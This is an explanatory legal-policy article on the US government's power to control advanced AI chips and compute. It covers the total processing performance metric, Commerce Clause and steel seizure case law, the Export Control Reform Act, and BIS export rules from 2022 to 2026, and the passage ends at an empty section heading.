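# Legal limits on US government control of advanced chips and computing power

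## How chips are measured and where federal power over them comes from

Advanced chips are the processors that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The US government restricts who abroad may buy them, mainly through licensing rules from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls on commercial goods. BIS acts under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). Some proposals would also restrict who in the United States may own or use large amounts of computing power ("compute"). Whether any of these controls binds a company depends on how the government decides which chips are covered and where it gets the power to regulate them.

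### The chips and the companies that hold them

Most advanced chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first designed to draw images for games. AI work consists largely of multiplying big arrays of numbers, and a GPU does many of those multiplications at the same time. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that this makes GPUs better suited to AI than the general-purpose processor in an ordinary computer.

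Developers need compute to train a model and then to run many copies of it for users. Training means running huge amounts of data through the model and adjusting its internal numbers. For an advanced system, this takes tens of thousands of chips, according to *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024). The figure is plausible. Nvidia's H100, a data-center GPU announced in 2022, performs at most about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations for training runs. A run of that size would take one H100 about 3,200 years at full speed, and 20,000 of them a little under two months. Real runs take longer because chips spend part of their time waiting for data.

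AI developers still need more chips, even as chips get faster. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's best data-center GPUs doubled every 1.43 years, and they cite estimates that AI's demand for compute doubles every 6 to 10 months. At those rates, demand grows roughly three- to sevenfold in the time chip speed takes to double. Developers have to make up the difference with more chips, longer runs or lower-precision arithmetic.

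Few companies supply advanced chips. Nvidia designs the H100, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes it, using a process customized for Nvidia that puts 80 billion transistors on the chip (Nvidia 2022). AMD and Intel sell competing GPUs and have narrowed Nvidia's lead without displacing it. Cloud companies such as Microsoft buy thousands of chips, install them in data centers and rent out time on them. Heim and colleagues observed in 2024 that almost all start-ups working on advanced AI had partnered with large US cloud providers. Because different companies often design a chip, own it and run models on it, a rule about selling chips applies to different companies from a rule about using them.

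Governments try to control chips partly because the supply is so concentrated. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue that data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy and hard to control, whereas chips are physical objects that officials can count and withhold. They also acknowledge that better algorithms keep lowering the compute that a given ability requires, and that some specialized models never needed much. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10^23 operations to train, which a hundred H100s could in principle finish in under two weeks. A control on large stocks of chips would miss a dangerous model trained with so little compute.

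### Total processing performance

Export rules need a number that separates advanced chips from ordinary ones. In October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first tried multiplying a chip's trillions of operations per second by the bit length of each operation. Companies complained that "operation" was undefined and that the industry used the term inconsistently. BIS agreed, and its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the measure with total processing performance (TPP).

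The full definition appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation, added up over all the processing units on the chip.

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of times per second, in trillions, that the chip can multiply two numbers and add a third. Chipmakers' datasheets conventionally count that calculation as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. The speed printed on the datasheet is therefore usually 2 × MacTOPS, and the exporter multiplies it by the bit length.

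Many datasheets quote speeds "with sparsity", a technique that doubles the rated speed by letting the chip skip part of the work when at least two of every four numbers are zero. BIS counts only the speed for dense data, where the chip skips nothing. Nvidia's datasheet lists the main version of the H100, called SXM, at 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations a second with sparsity. According to a footnote, the speed is half that without sparsity, so BIS counts 1,979 trillion.

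| Precision (H100 SXM, tensor cores) | Published speed, trillions per second | Dense speed | × bit length = TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 3,958 | 1,979 | 15,832 |
| 16-bit | 1,979 | 989.5 | 15,832 |
| 64-bit | 67 (already dense) | 67 | 4,288 |

The 8-bit and 16-bit rows match because the chip does twice as many operations when the numbers are half as long, and multiplying by bit length cancels the gain. The 64-bit row is far lower because Nvidia built the chip for AI and gave less of it to the high-precision arithmetic that scientists use. When the results differ, BIS takes the highest, so the H100's TPP is 15,832. TPP also varies between versions of the H100. The University of Tübingen's *H100* page, a guide for users of its computing cluster, lists the PCIe version at 3,026 trillion 8-bit operations with sparsity, which works out to a TPP of 12,104.

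A chip falls into the top category of BIS's control list if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its "performance density" (TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters) is at least 5.92. The second test covers small chips that are fast for their size. For example, a chip with a TPP of exactly 1,600 meets it if its area is about 270 square millimeters or less. The H100 meets both tests, with a TPP more than three times the 4,800 threshold and a density of about 19.

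A higher TPP threshold affects license review for sales to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows officials to consider applications case by case, instead of presuming denial as before, for chips with a TPP below 21,000 that also meet a limit on memory speed and a list of other conditions. The H100's TPP is 15,832 under the dense-data convention, which puts it below the threshold, but using the sparse figure would double it to 31,664 and put it above.

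### From the Constitution to an agency rule

BIS, not Congress, chose the figures 4,800 and 21,000. It could do so only because of a chain of authority that begins in the Constitution.

The federal government has only the powers that the Constitution gives it. One of these is Congress's power to regulate commerce with foreign nations and among the states. The power over foreign commerce easily covers chip exports. To control chips that never leave the country, Congress has to rely on its power over interstate commerce. The leading modern case on the limits of that power is Gonzales v. Raich, which concerned marijuana.

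*Gonzales v. Raich* (2005) involved two California patients who used marijuana on a doctor's recommendation, as state law allowed. One grew her own and the other got hers free from local caregivers. Federal agents destroyed the first patient's six plants under the Controlled Substances Act, which bans marijuana nationwide, and both patients sued. They argued that Congress's power over interstate commerce could not cover a plant that nobody sold and that never crossed a state line. The Court ruled against them, 6 to 3. According to its official summary, reproduced on Justia's *Gonzales v. Raich, 545 U.S. 1 (2005)* page, Congress may regulate purely local activity if it belongs to a class of economic activity that, taken as a whole, substantially affects interstate commerce. The government only had to show that Congress had a "rational basis" for believing in that effect.

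The Court relied on *Wickard v. Filburn* (1942), in which a farmer had grown wheat for his own use beyond a federal quota. His wheat alone did not affect the national price, but it did when combined with that of all the other farmers in his position. The patients relied on two more recent cases, *United States v. Lopez* and *United States v. Morrison*, in which the Court had struck down federal laws about guns near schools and violence against women as beyond the commerce power. The majority answered that those laws had nothing to do with economic activity, whereas the drug statute regulated the production and use of a commodity with a large market.

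Chips seem easier to bring under federal power than the homegrown marijuana in *Raich*. Companies trade them in an enormous interstate and international market, and most AI developers use them to make money. In *Raich*, the Court also accepted that officials would struggle to tell locally grown marijuana from the rest, and that some of it would be diverted into illegal channels. Congress could similarly reason that a chip sold freely in Texas may be smuggled abroad, and that export controls will miss some chips unless someone tracks them at home. Congress could therefore probably regulate even the domestic possession and use of chips.

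The answer is only "probably" because the opposing view has serious defenders. Dissenting in *Gonzales v. Raich*, Thomas (2005) wrote that if Congress could regulate the patients' marijuana, "then it can regulate virtually anything". Part of his objection applies less to chips, because he stressed that nobody had bought or sold the marijuana, and chips are usually bought and sold. But he also argued that merely possessing a thing, or using it on one's own property, is not commerce as the framers understood the word. A Court that adopted his reading would readily uphold a ban on selling chips across state lines but would find it hard to uphold a ban on running them. *Raich* also concerned a comprehensive statute that Congress had already passed, and whether Congress could regulate chips domestically is a separate question from whether it has done so.

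That difference is critical for agencies, because an agency has none of Congress's constitutional powers, only the powers a statute gives it. Lawyers call such a grant a delegation, and the drug law in *Raich* contains a simple one. According to the opinion on FindLaw, Congress set up five schedules of controlled drugs and let the Attorney General add drugs, remove them or move them between schedules after consulting the health secretary. Chip controls work in much the same way. In the 2026 rule, BIS cites ECRA as its authority to regulate exports, keep a list of controlled items and require licenses for them. Congress left it to BIS to fill in that list. BIS would have no authority to regulate something outside the terms of the delegation, even if Congress could have regulated it directly.

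### The steel seizure case

The classic example of executive action without a statute behind it is President Truman's seizure of steel mills during the Korean War. In April 1952, hours before a nationwide steelworkers' strike was due to begin, Truman ordered his Secretary of Commerce, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills and keep them running, because he believed a stoppage would endanger the supply of weapons. The companies sued, and on June 2 the Supreme Court ruled against the President by 6 to 3 in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (Annenberg Classroom).

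The government argued that the seizure was necessary to avert a national catastrophe, and that past practice and court decisions supported the President's inherent power, as chief executive and commander in chief, to act in such an emergency. Justice Black, writing for the Court, replied that a President could get such a power only from a statute or the Constitution (opinion on FindLaw). No statute authorized the seizure, and in 1947 Congress had voted down a proposal to let the government seize plants in labor disputes. On the Constitution, Black held that the President's command of the armed forces did not let him take over private factories at home to prevent a strike, and that his duty to carry out the laws did not give him the power to make them.

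Justice Jackson agreed with the result in a concurrence that the National Constitution Center calls influential. He wrote that the President's power is greatest when Congress has authorized the act, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the act goes against what Congress has decided.

A President who ordered the Commerce Department to take over data centers, citing only national security, would be close to Truman's position in *Youngstown*. In 1952 the government conceded that it was not relying on a statute. The Defense Production Act was available, but the government called the Act's seizure procedure "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming". Few disputes over chips are likely to be that clear-cut, because a modern administration would almost certainly cite some statute, and the argument would be about whether it authorized the action. The Court now demands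 especially clear statutory language for vast economic questions. *Youngstown* settles that the President needs a source of power, but it gives less help in deciding how much power a loosely worded statute confers.

### Three questions for any chip rule

Anyone assessing a chip rule can ask whether Congress granted the power, whether the Constitution forbids the act even with Congress's approval, and whether the government must pay the people whose property the rule affects. The answer to one question does not necessarily settle the others.

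Suppose the President orders officials to seize 20,000 H100s from a cloud company for military use, with no statute to support the order. Like Truman's seizure of the steel mills, this one would fail because the President had no authority to order it. Now suppose Congress had passed a law authorizing the seizure but providing no payment. The President would then have authority, and Congress has the power to grant it, since Justice Black wrote in *Youngstown* that Congress "can authorize the taking of private property for public use". But the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property, so the cloud company would have a claim for the value of its chips.

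The government also cannot make up for missing authority by offering to pay. In 1952 it argued that the courts need not halt the seizure because the companies could recover full compensation later if it proved unlawful. The Court disagreed, noting that its earlier decisions cast doubt on whether owners could recover for property that officials had taken unlawfully.

A rule can fail the second question even if Congress has authorized it. The Constitution bars Congress from taxing exports, so a statute telling the Commerce Department to collect a tax on every H100 sold abroad would be void. The third question is easy only when the government physically takes the chips. Most chip rules leave them with their owner and limit who may buy them or what they may run, and courts have separate tests for when such restrictions require compensation.

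## What the Export Control Reform Act allows

From 2001 to 2018, the government controlled commercial exports under emergency powers. The Export Administration Act of 1979 lapsed in August 2001, and the President kept its regulations in force under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets a President regulate foreign dealings in a declared emergency (Moloney 2025, *BIS Meets Loper Bright*). Congress replaced that arrangement with the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) in August 2018. Unlike earlier export control statutes, ECRA has no expiration date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*.

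ECRA also keeps the old regulations in force until officials change them. *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls* (2018), by the law firm Akin Gump, describes the statute as codifying long-standing BIS policies. Government lawyers can therefore defend an older BIS practice by arguing that Congress knew about it and did not change it.

### The powers Congress granted

ECRA is codified in sections 4801 to 4852 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code, *War and National Defense*. Under section 4812, the President "shall control" exports, reexports and in-country transfers of items "subject to the jurisdiction of the United States", whether by Americans or foreigners. The President must also control what US persons do, "wherever located", in connection with nuclear explosives, missiles, chemical or biological weapons, plants for making chemical weapons precursors, foreign maritime nuclear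 projects, and foreign military, security or intelligence services.

An "item" is a commodity, software or technology, so the term covers a chip, the programs that run on it and the know-how for making it. Exporting includes sending an item out of the United States in any manner, so a company that ships chips to its own office abroad is exporting them even if no one buys them. Reexporting includes sending an item from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer is a change in an item's user or use "within the same foreign country". Under these definitions, the United States can control a chip long after it has left the country.

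ECRA does not define an important phrase, "subject to the jurisdiction of the United States". It comes closest by defining a "controlled" item as one subject to that jurisdiction, which is circular, so BIS had to work out for itself which foreign-made goods count.

The power over US persons covers citizens anywhere in the world, companies organized under US law and anyone physically in the United States. It applies only to six subjects, which do not include AI or computing. BIS could use this power to require a license from an American engineer in Dubai who helps a foreign intelligence service train a model, but not from one who helps a foreign retailer build a chatbot.

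Under Section 4813 of the U.S. Code, the Commerce Department keeps lists of controlled items and threatening foreign persons, requires licenses, and sets conditions on those licenses. It can also demand information, monitor shipments, and inspect or seize items. A final catch-all provision allows "any other action as is necessary to carry out" the statute, provided no other law prohibits it.

### From a power to a license requirement

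The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) exercises these powers through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). An exporter must first determine whether its item is "subject to the EAR". According to the bureau's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, the EAR cover everything located in the United States, every US-origin item wherever it is, and some foreign-made items. An item doesn't have to be sensitive to be covered, and under the Code of Federal Regulations even "purely civilian items" are subject to the EAR. Being subject to the EAR only means that BIS may regulate an item, and other parts of the rules determine whether anyone needs a license.

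The exporter next classifies the item. BIS's Commerce Control List gives each type of controlled item a classification number, and chips above the performance thresholds fall under 3A090. An item that is subject to the EAR but is not on the list falls into a residual class called EAR99. The list entry gives the reasons for control, which the exporter checks against the destination country.

The exporter must then check who will receive the item and how they will use it. *AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2025) explains that a US-origin item not on the control list is still subject to controls on its end user and end use. For example, a keyboard made in Ohio may need no license for most buyers in China but need one for a blacklisted company there. If a license is required, the exporter checks for an exception and, if there is none, applies to BIS, which ECRA bars from charging a fee.

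### Chips made in foreign factories

TSMC makes most advanced chips in Taiwan, so they would largely escape these rules if BIS could control only goods made in the United States. BIS uses its foreign direct product rules to control chips made abroad. In 2022, it gathered those rules into one section of the EAR. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Direct Product Rules* (2022) explains that BIS placed them in the part on scope because they determine whether a foreign-made item is subject to the EAR.

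A foreign-made chip can meet the test in two ways. It may be the direct product of specified US-controlled technology or software, such as a controlled chip design. Or it may come from a factory that is itself the product of specified US technology or software, or that has a "major component" that is. BIS defines a major component as equipment essential to production, including testing equipment. One essential machine can therefore be enough for a Taiwanese factory's chips to meet the test, even if no American owns the factory or works there.

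BIS then narrows each rule by product, destination or customer. In 2020, it used a customer-based rule against the Chinese company Huawei. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), that change subjected any firm to US controls if it used US technology, software or equipment to make chips for Huawei. The advanced computing rule is based on product. It covers chips classified under 3A090, and as of August 2026 it applied to chips bound for "any location worldwide".

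A foreign manufacturer could object that this stretches the word "jurisdiction". If a Taiwanese company sells a Taiwanese-made chip to a Malaysian buyer, neither party is American and the chip never enters the United States. The government has the stronger argument, in part because ECRA expressly covers transfers by foreign persons. When Congress passed ECRA, it also continued the existing regulations, which included an older foreign direct product rule. And in the No Technology for Terror Act of 2024, which concerns Iran, Congress adopted the definition of "direct product" from BIS's regulations. It would be odd for Congress to borrow that definition if it thought the whole rule was unlawful, though this does not prove that every later expansion of the rule is valid.

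BIS has a separate "de minimis" rule for foreign products that contain American parts. Suppose a Taiwanese company sells a $100,000 machine in which controlled US-origin parts make up $20,000, or 20 percent, of the value. The limit for most destinations is 25 percent, so the de minimis rule leaves the machine outside the EAR if it goes to Malaysia. For a few countries, such as Iran, the limit is 10 percent, and the same machine is subject to the EAR. For some products the limit is zero. Certain chipmaking machines bound for China, for example, are subject to the EAR if they contain even one controlled US-origin chip.

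The de minimis rule matters less for AI chips themselves. A chip straight from a Taiwanese factory may contain few or no American parts, however much American design work went into it. The foreign direct product rule covers it because of how it was designed or made.

### One chip, sold to Texas, Malaysia and China

Suppose a California company designs a chip with the same total processing performance as Nvidia's H100 and hires a factory in Taiwan to make it.

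| Step | Legal category | Main provision | Is a license necessary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The designer sends the design files to Taiwan | Export of technology | EAR § 734.13 | Depends on the rules for Taiwan |
| The factory finishes the chip | Foreign direct product, now subject to the EAR | EAR § 734.9(h) | Not for making it |
| The chip goes from Taiwan to Texas | Neither an export nor a reexport | EAR §§ 734.13, 734.14 | No |
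| The chip goes from Taiwan to Malaysia | Reexport | EAR § 734.14 | Depends on the country rules in § 742.6 |
| The Texas buyer ships it to Malaysia | Export | EAR § 734.13 | Same country rules |
| One Malaysian company sells it to another | In-country transfer | EAR § 734.16 | Depends on the rules for Malaysia and the new user |
| The chip goes from Taiwan or Malaysia to China | Reexport | EAR §§ 734.14, 742.6 | Yes |

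The shipment to Texas is neither an export nor a reexport, because an export has to leave the United States and a reexport has to end in a foreign country. The chip remains subject to the EAR after it arrives, like everything else in the country, but the EAR require no license to bring it in.

Malaysia is the hardest of the three destinations to state a lasting rule for. BIS has jurisdiction over the chip, but it decides by regulation which destinations require a license, and those regulations can change. In January 2025, it issued a rule that would have extended licensing to most of the world, but the Trump administration later rescinded it. If the chip will only pass through Malaysia on its way to China, BIS treats the shipment as an export to China.

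The designer or its distributor needs a license to export the chip to China. Like the H100, the chip is below the performance limit for case-by-case review in BIS's 2026 policy, but the chip and the sale must also meet the other conditions.

### Engineers, blacklisted companies and private letters

ECRA counts the release of technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States as an export, which BIS calls a "deemed export". If the chip designer employs a Chinese engineer on a work visa and a colleague shows her controlled design files, BIS treats the company as having exported them to China, her country of citizenship. The company would not need a license to show her the files if she became a permanent resident, because ECRA's definition of a foreign person excludes permanent residents. Until then, she is a foreign person when she receives technology, but she is also a "US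 person" because she is in the United States.

Deemed exports cover technology and source code but not physical goods, so selling a finished chip to a foreign engineer in a San Jose shop is not a deemed export. BIS also excludes published information and the results of basic research that scientists intend to publish, so anyone may read a conference paper on chip design.

BIS's Entity List restricts exports by recipient. It names foreign companies, institutions and people who can receive goods subject to the EAR only under a license, usually with a presumption that BIS will refuse. A committee from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and the Treasury decides who is on it. Moloney notes that the committee can add a name by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one.

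A list of names is easy to understand, but companies can get around it fairly easily. Huawei sold its Honor business to a Chinese government consortium in 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service. BIS did not list Honor, which could then resume partnerships with US firms. In September 2025, BIS extended the list's restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones, but in November it suspended that rule for a year.

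BIS can also act faster and more quietly by telling a single company that it needs a license. Section 4813 allows this "by specific notice", and exporters call the result an "is informed" letter. For foreign-made goods, only two senior officials may give the notice or direct someone else to give it. They may give it orally if written notice follows within two working days. In 2025, BIS told makers of chip-design software that they needed licenses to sell to China. It withdrew the requirement in July, after China agreed to resume licensing exports of rare earth magnets to US firms.

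ECRA's text gives these letters slightly weaker support outside the United States. Its wording on notices says that a license "is required to export" and doesn't mention reexports or in-country transfers. BIS's regulation also covers foreign-made goods outside the United States, so a foreign company that received such a notice could argue that BIS had gone beyond the statute. BIS could cite its general power to license reexports, or the catch-all, in response.

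Congress set up a slower process for "emerging and foundational technologies". Section 4817 of the U.S. Code requires the President to lead a continuing search across agencies for technologies that are essential to national security and not already covered by certain existing controls. Officials must consider how far other countries have developed a technology, how controls would affect its development in the United States, and whether controls would slow its spread. They must also take public comments. Once they identify a technology, the Commerce Department generally has to require a license to export it to any country under a US embargo, including an arms embargo.

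Cremean finds that the government has been slow to add AI to the control list, and that its AI controls have focused on hardware. BIS can add a chip to the list under its general power in section 4813, without going through the section 4817 process. Section 4813 does not include the three considerations that Congress wrote into section 4817.

### Sales and use inside the United States

Suppose the Texas buyer, a cloud company in Austin, sells its chip to a hospital in Ohio. The company needs no license. The sale is not an export because the chip stays in the country, and it is not an in-country transfer because ECRA limits that term to transfers within a "foreign country". The Bureau of Industry and Security's regulations also provide that moving items among the states and US territories is not an export, reexport or transfer.

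Under the Export Control Reform Act, a hospital in Ohio does not need a license to run an advanced chip. If a hospital in Kuala Lumpur bought the same chip for medical research and then switched it to military work, the change of use would be an in-country transfer, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could require a license. The Act has no equivalent provision for changes of use within the United States, so a rule requiring Americans to get permission before training a large model on their own chips would need some other source of authority.

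ECRA does affect a few things Americans do at home. A seller in Austin commits an offense if it helps a buyer smuggle chips to China, because section 4819 forbids anyone to "cause or aid" a violation. ECRA's power over US persons also applies at home, so BIS could restrict a company in Ohio that trains a model for a foreign intelligence service.

BIS's power to demand information is more contested. It can require US persons to supply whatever information is "necessary to carry out" the statute. BIS could argue that this lets it make domestic owners report resales of advanced chips, because it cannot stop smuggling without knowing where the chips are. That argument is credible because the information would serve an export control. It is much weaker as a basis for requiring a license for the resale itself, or reports on what people compute. The catch-all provision does not obviously help BIS,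 because it covers actions that carry out the statute, and Congress focused the statute on exports and a short list of dangerous activities.

### The limits in the policy statement

In section 4811 of the U.S. Code, Congress also set out the purposes of export controls. Officials may use them "only after full consideration of the impact on the economy" and "only to the extent necessary" to restrict exports that would significantly add to another country's military potential, to the detriment of US security, and to further US foreign policy or meet international obligations. The same section calls for controls that focus on "core technologies" and for continuing evaluation of their effect on American technological leadership. Congress added that controls the United States imposes alone are generally less effective when buyers can easily get the goods elsewhere.

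Paragraph 11 allows officials to use the statute "only in furtherance of all of the objectives" in the ten paragraphs before it. Taken literally, this would probably be the strictest limit, but it would be close to impossible to meet. The objectives include human rights, military cooperation with NATO allies and the competitiveness of American companies, and few chip rules could advance all of them. They also conflict. Refusing to sell H100s to China may deny computing power to its military, but it costs Nvidia revenue that could pay for research. A court would more likely read paragraph 11 as requiring officials to weigh the objectives together. Even then, a company would struggle to enforce it, because ECRA exempts BIS's decisions from most ordinary judicial review. Cremean argues that the economic provisions restrain BIS's power, but expects courts to uphold its export decisions.

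### Whether BIS reads "national security" too broadly

Challengers' more promising textual argument concerns the Entity List. Section 4813 requires the Commerce Department to list foreign persons who threaten national security and foreign policy, and it ties that list to one part of the policy statement, section 4811(2)(A). That subparagraph names five concerns: the spread of weapons, destabilizing build-ups of conventional arms, terrorism, military programs that could threaten the United States or its allies, and attacks on critical infrastructure. BIS's looser regulation lets the committee list an entity if "specific and articulable facts" give reasonable cause to believe that it poses a significant risk of acting against US national security or foreign policy interests. The regulation's examples are not exhaustive.

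Moloney argues that some listings are hard to match to the statute. BIS listed the Chinese chipmaker Fujian Jinhua in October 2018, citing a significant risk that it would become involved in activities harmful to US national security. Moloney thinks the reason was probably economic, that the company threatened the long-term viability of American chip manufacturing. Critics cited in the article go further and contend that "national security" has become a catch-all justification. China's commerce ministry has accused Washington of using the phrase to cover economic aggression.

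Two court decisions from 2024 give such critics more legal support. In *Loper Bright*, the Supreme Court told judges to interpret ambiguous statutes for themselves instead of accepting any reasonable reading by an agency. Later that year, a federal appeals court looked at dictionaries, precedent and the neighboring words in IEEPA and held in *Van Loon* that the Treasury had read the word "property" too broadly. A challenger could use the same method on ECRA and argue that "national security" takes its meaning from the weapons, terrorism and military programs in the cross-reference.

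The government's main answer relies on *Changji Esquel v. Raimondo*, a 2022 decision by the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. BIS had put a Chinese textile company on the Entity List over human rights abuses, which are not among the five concerns. The company argued that BIS had exceeded its power, but lost. By Moloney's account, the court reasoned that Congress cannot be expected to list every agency power, and that ECRA lets the Commerce Department take other actions necessary to carry out the statute. Protecting human rights is one of ECRA's purposes, though it appears in a different subparagraph from the one governing the list. The government can make a similar argument for Fujian Jinhua, because strengthening the defense industrial base is another of ECRA's purposes. It can also argue that threats change and BIS must be able to respond to ones Congress did not foresee.

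Moloney expects courts to keep upholding broad listings, and suggests that BIS protect itself by publishing its facts and citing the provision of ECRA it relies on. That forecast seems right, but *Esquel* is a weaker precedent than it looks. The court decided it before *Loper Bright* and asked whether BIS had clearly overstepped its authority. That test is easier for the government to pass than the one in *Loper Bright*, which requires courts to find the statute's best reading. But *Loper Bright* still allows Congress to give agencies discretion, and ECRA's reference to persons who "are determined to be a threat" seems to grant it.

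Most chip controls would remain in force even if the government lost on this point. A company that uses advanced chips to design weapons fits within "military programs" even on the narrowest reading of that phrase. BIS's performance thresholds do not depend on the Entity List provision, because Congress gave the department a separate power to list items.

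## How the Commerce Department has used export controls on AI chips

The power to list items and require licenses for them can support very different chip policies. Since October 2022, without new licensing powers from Congress, BIS has blocked most sales of advanced chips to China, required licenses for sales worldwide, dropped that requirement, made some sales to China possible again, and added a license requirement for five countries where it sees a high risk of smuggling.

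| Date and instrument | Threshold | Countries | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022, interim final rule | Processing score of at least 4,800 and transfer speed of at least 600 gigabytes a second | China | Licenses required, with denial usually presumed |
| October 2023, interim final rule | TPP of at least 4,800, or TPP of at least 1,600 with a performance density of at least 5.92 | China and more than 40 others | No more transfer-speed test; new rule on where buyers have their headquarters |
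| January 2025, interim final rule (AI Diffusion Rule) | Same chips, plus closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations | Worldwide, with exceptions for close allies | Limits on most countries' purchases; first control on model weights |
| May 2025, press release | None | Worldwide | No enforcement of the Diffusion Rule |
| January 2026, final rule | TPP below 21,000 and memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes a second | China and Macau | Case-by-case review instead of presumed denial |
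| November 2026, interim final rule | Same chips as in October 2023 | Adds Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand | Most of the Diffusion Rule rescinded |

An interim final rule takes effect before the agency has considered public comments, so exporters usually had to comply first and object afterwards.

### Closing the gaps in the first rule

The October 2022 rule required a license to export a chip to China only if the chip reached two thresholds, one for arithmetic speed and one for how fast it could exchange data with other chips. The second matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips at once. Nvidia responded by designing the H800 for Chinese customers. It did AI arithmetic about as fast as the H100, but Nvidia slowed its connections to 400 gigabytes a second so that it fell outside the rule.

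In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) replaced its transfer-speed test with tests based on total processing performance (TPP) and performance density, so Nvidia's H800 then needed a license. BIS also extended the license requirement to countries such as Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam, partly because Chinese buyers could get chips through them. It reviewed license applications with a presumption of approval for most of those countries and a presumption of denial for China.

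Another change dealt with Chinese companies that buy chips abroad. Since November 17, 2023, exporters have needed a license to send these chips to companies based in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, and to those companies' subsidiaries elsewhere, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). For example, a seller needed a license to supply a Chinese company's subsidiary in Kuala Lumpur, but not a Malaysian-owned company there.

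### Licensing the whole world

A week before President Biden left office in January 2025, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It required a license to send the top category of chips to any country and imposed new controls on closed model weights (Hogan Lovells, *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*, 2025). Exporters had until May 15 to comply with most of it.

BIS exempted many sales to 18 close allies, including Japan and the United Kingdom. For most other countries not under a US arms embargo, including Poland and India, BIS would presume approval until a country's total reached about 790 million TPP (total processing performance) for 2025 to 2027. That is roughly 50,000 H100s at 15,832 TPP each. Separate rules covered smaller orders and approved data center operators.

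Model weights are the numbers set during a model's training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it, so a control on chips is of little use if the weights leak. BIS classified the weights as a kind of technology, which ECRA lets it control, and set the threshold for control at 10^26 training operations. It excluded weights that a developer had published, as it generally does with published information.

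Exporters could have argued that worldwide licensing went further than ECRA allows, because Congress told officials to restrict exports "only to the extent necessary". Requiring a license to sell chips to Poland is hard to defend as a direct limit on Poland's military. The government could have answered that Chinese buyers obtain chips through third countries, and that ECRA's licensing power is not limited to exports to adversaries. That answer seems to justify requiring licenses better than it justifies a numerical cap on chips for a NATO ally. Courts never had to decide, because the next administration dropped the rule.

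### How the Trump administration changed course

On May 13, 2025, two days before the compliance date, BIS announced that it had told its staff not to enforce the Diffusion Rule. In its press release, BIS called the rule's policies "ill-conceived and counterproductive" and cited American leadership in AI as the reason for the change. ECRA's competing objectives include both that leadership and denying military strength to rivals, so an administration can reach nearly opposite results by giving more weight to leadership.

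Nvidia's H200 is eligible for the case-by-case review that the Bureau of Industry and Security introduced for China and Macau in January 2026. The chip has the same total processing performance (TPP) as the H100 and a memory speed of 4,800 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's newer B200, with a TPP of about 36,000, remains under the presumption of denial.

Among other conditions, BIS (2026) requires the exporter to show that production for China will not take factory capacity away from similar or better chips for American users. For each product, the computing power a company ships to China may not exceed 50 percent of what it ships to US customers. If Nvidia supplies a million H200s in the United States, it can send at most 500,000 to China. A chip built only for the Chinese market would have a quota of zero. The buyer must demonstrate adequate security procedures, and an independent laboratory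 in the United States must test the chips to verify their performance.

Chips made in Taiwan must enter the United States for testing before they go to China. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, easier license review appears to be tied to a 25 percent tariff on those imports, and the tariff carried out President Trump's plan to allow the sales in exchange for a share of the revenue.

BIS tightened its controls again in November with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which restricts chips for foreign data centers that supply large amounts of compute to Chinese companies. It also requires a license to send advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand. The Commerce Secretary can designate more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser. Companies with a US headquarters or a US ultimate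 parent are exempt from the five-country requirement if the exporter files certain reports, so an American cloud company could equip a data center in Malaysia without the license a Malaysian competitor would need for the same chips.

BIS warned that countries that tolerate evasion could also face import restrictions. ECRA covers exports, so the government would need another law to restrict imports, such as Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the President adjust imports that threaten national security.

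The same rule formally rescinded most of the Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) points out that BIS kept the worldwide reach of its foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. A chip made in Taiwan and sold to Poland remains subject to US export rules even though the general license requirement for Poland is gone, so BIS could bring back a license requirement without first extending its jurisdiction. The November rule took effect on publication, with comments open until January 19, 2027.

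Unusually, BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. A legal challenge arguing that Congress assigned this work to Commerce would look weak, because ECRA gives the underlying power to the President and Commerce issued the rule in its own name.

### Suspending a regulation by press release

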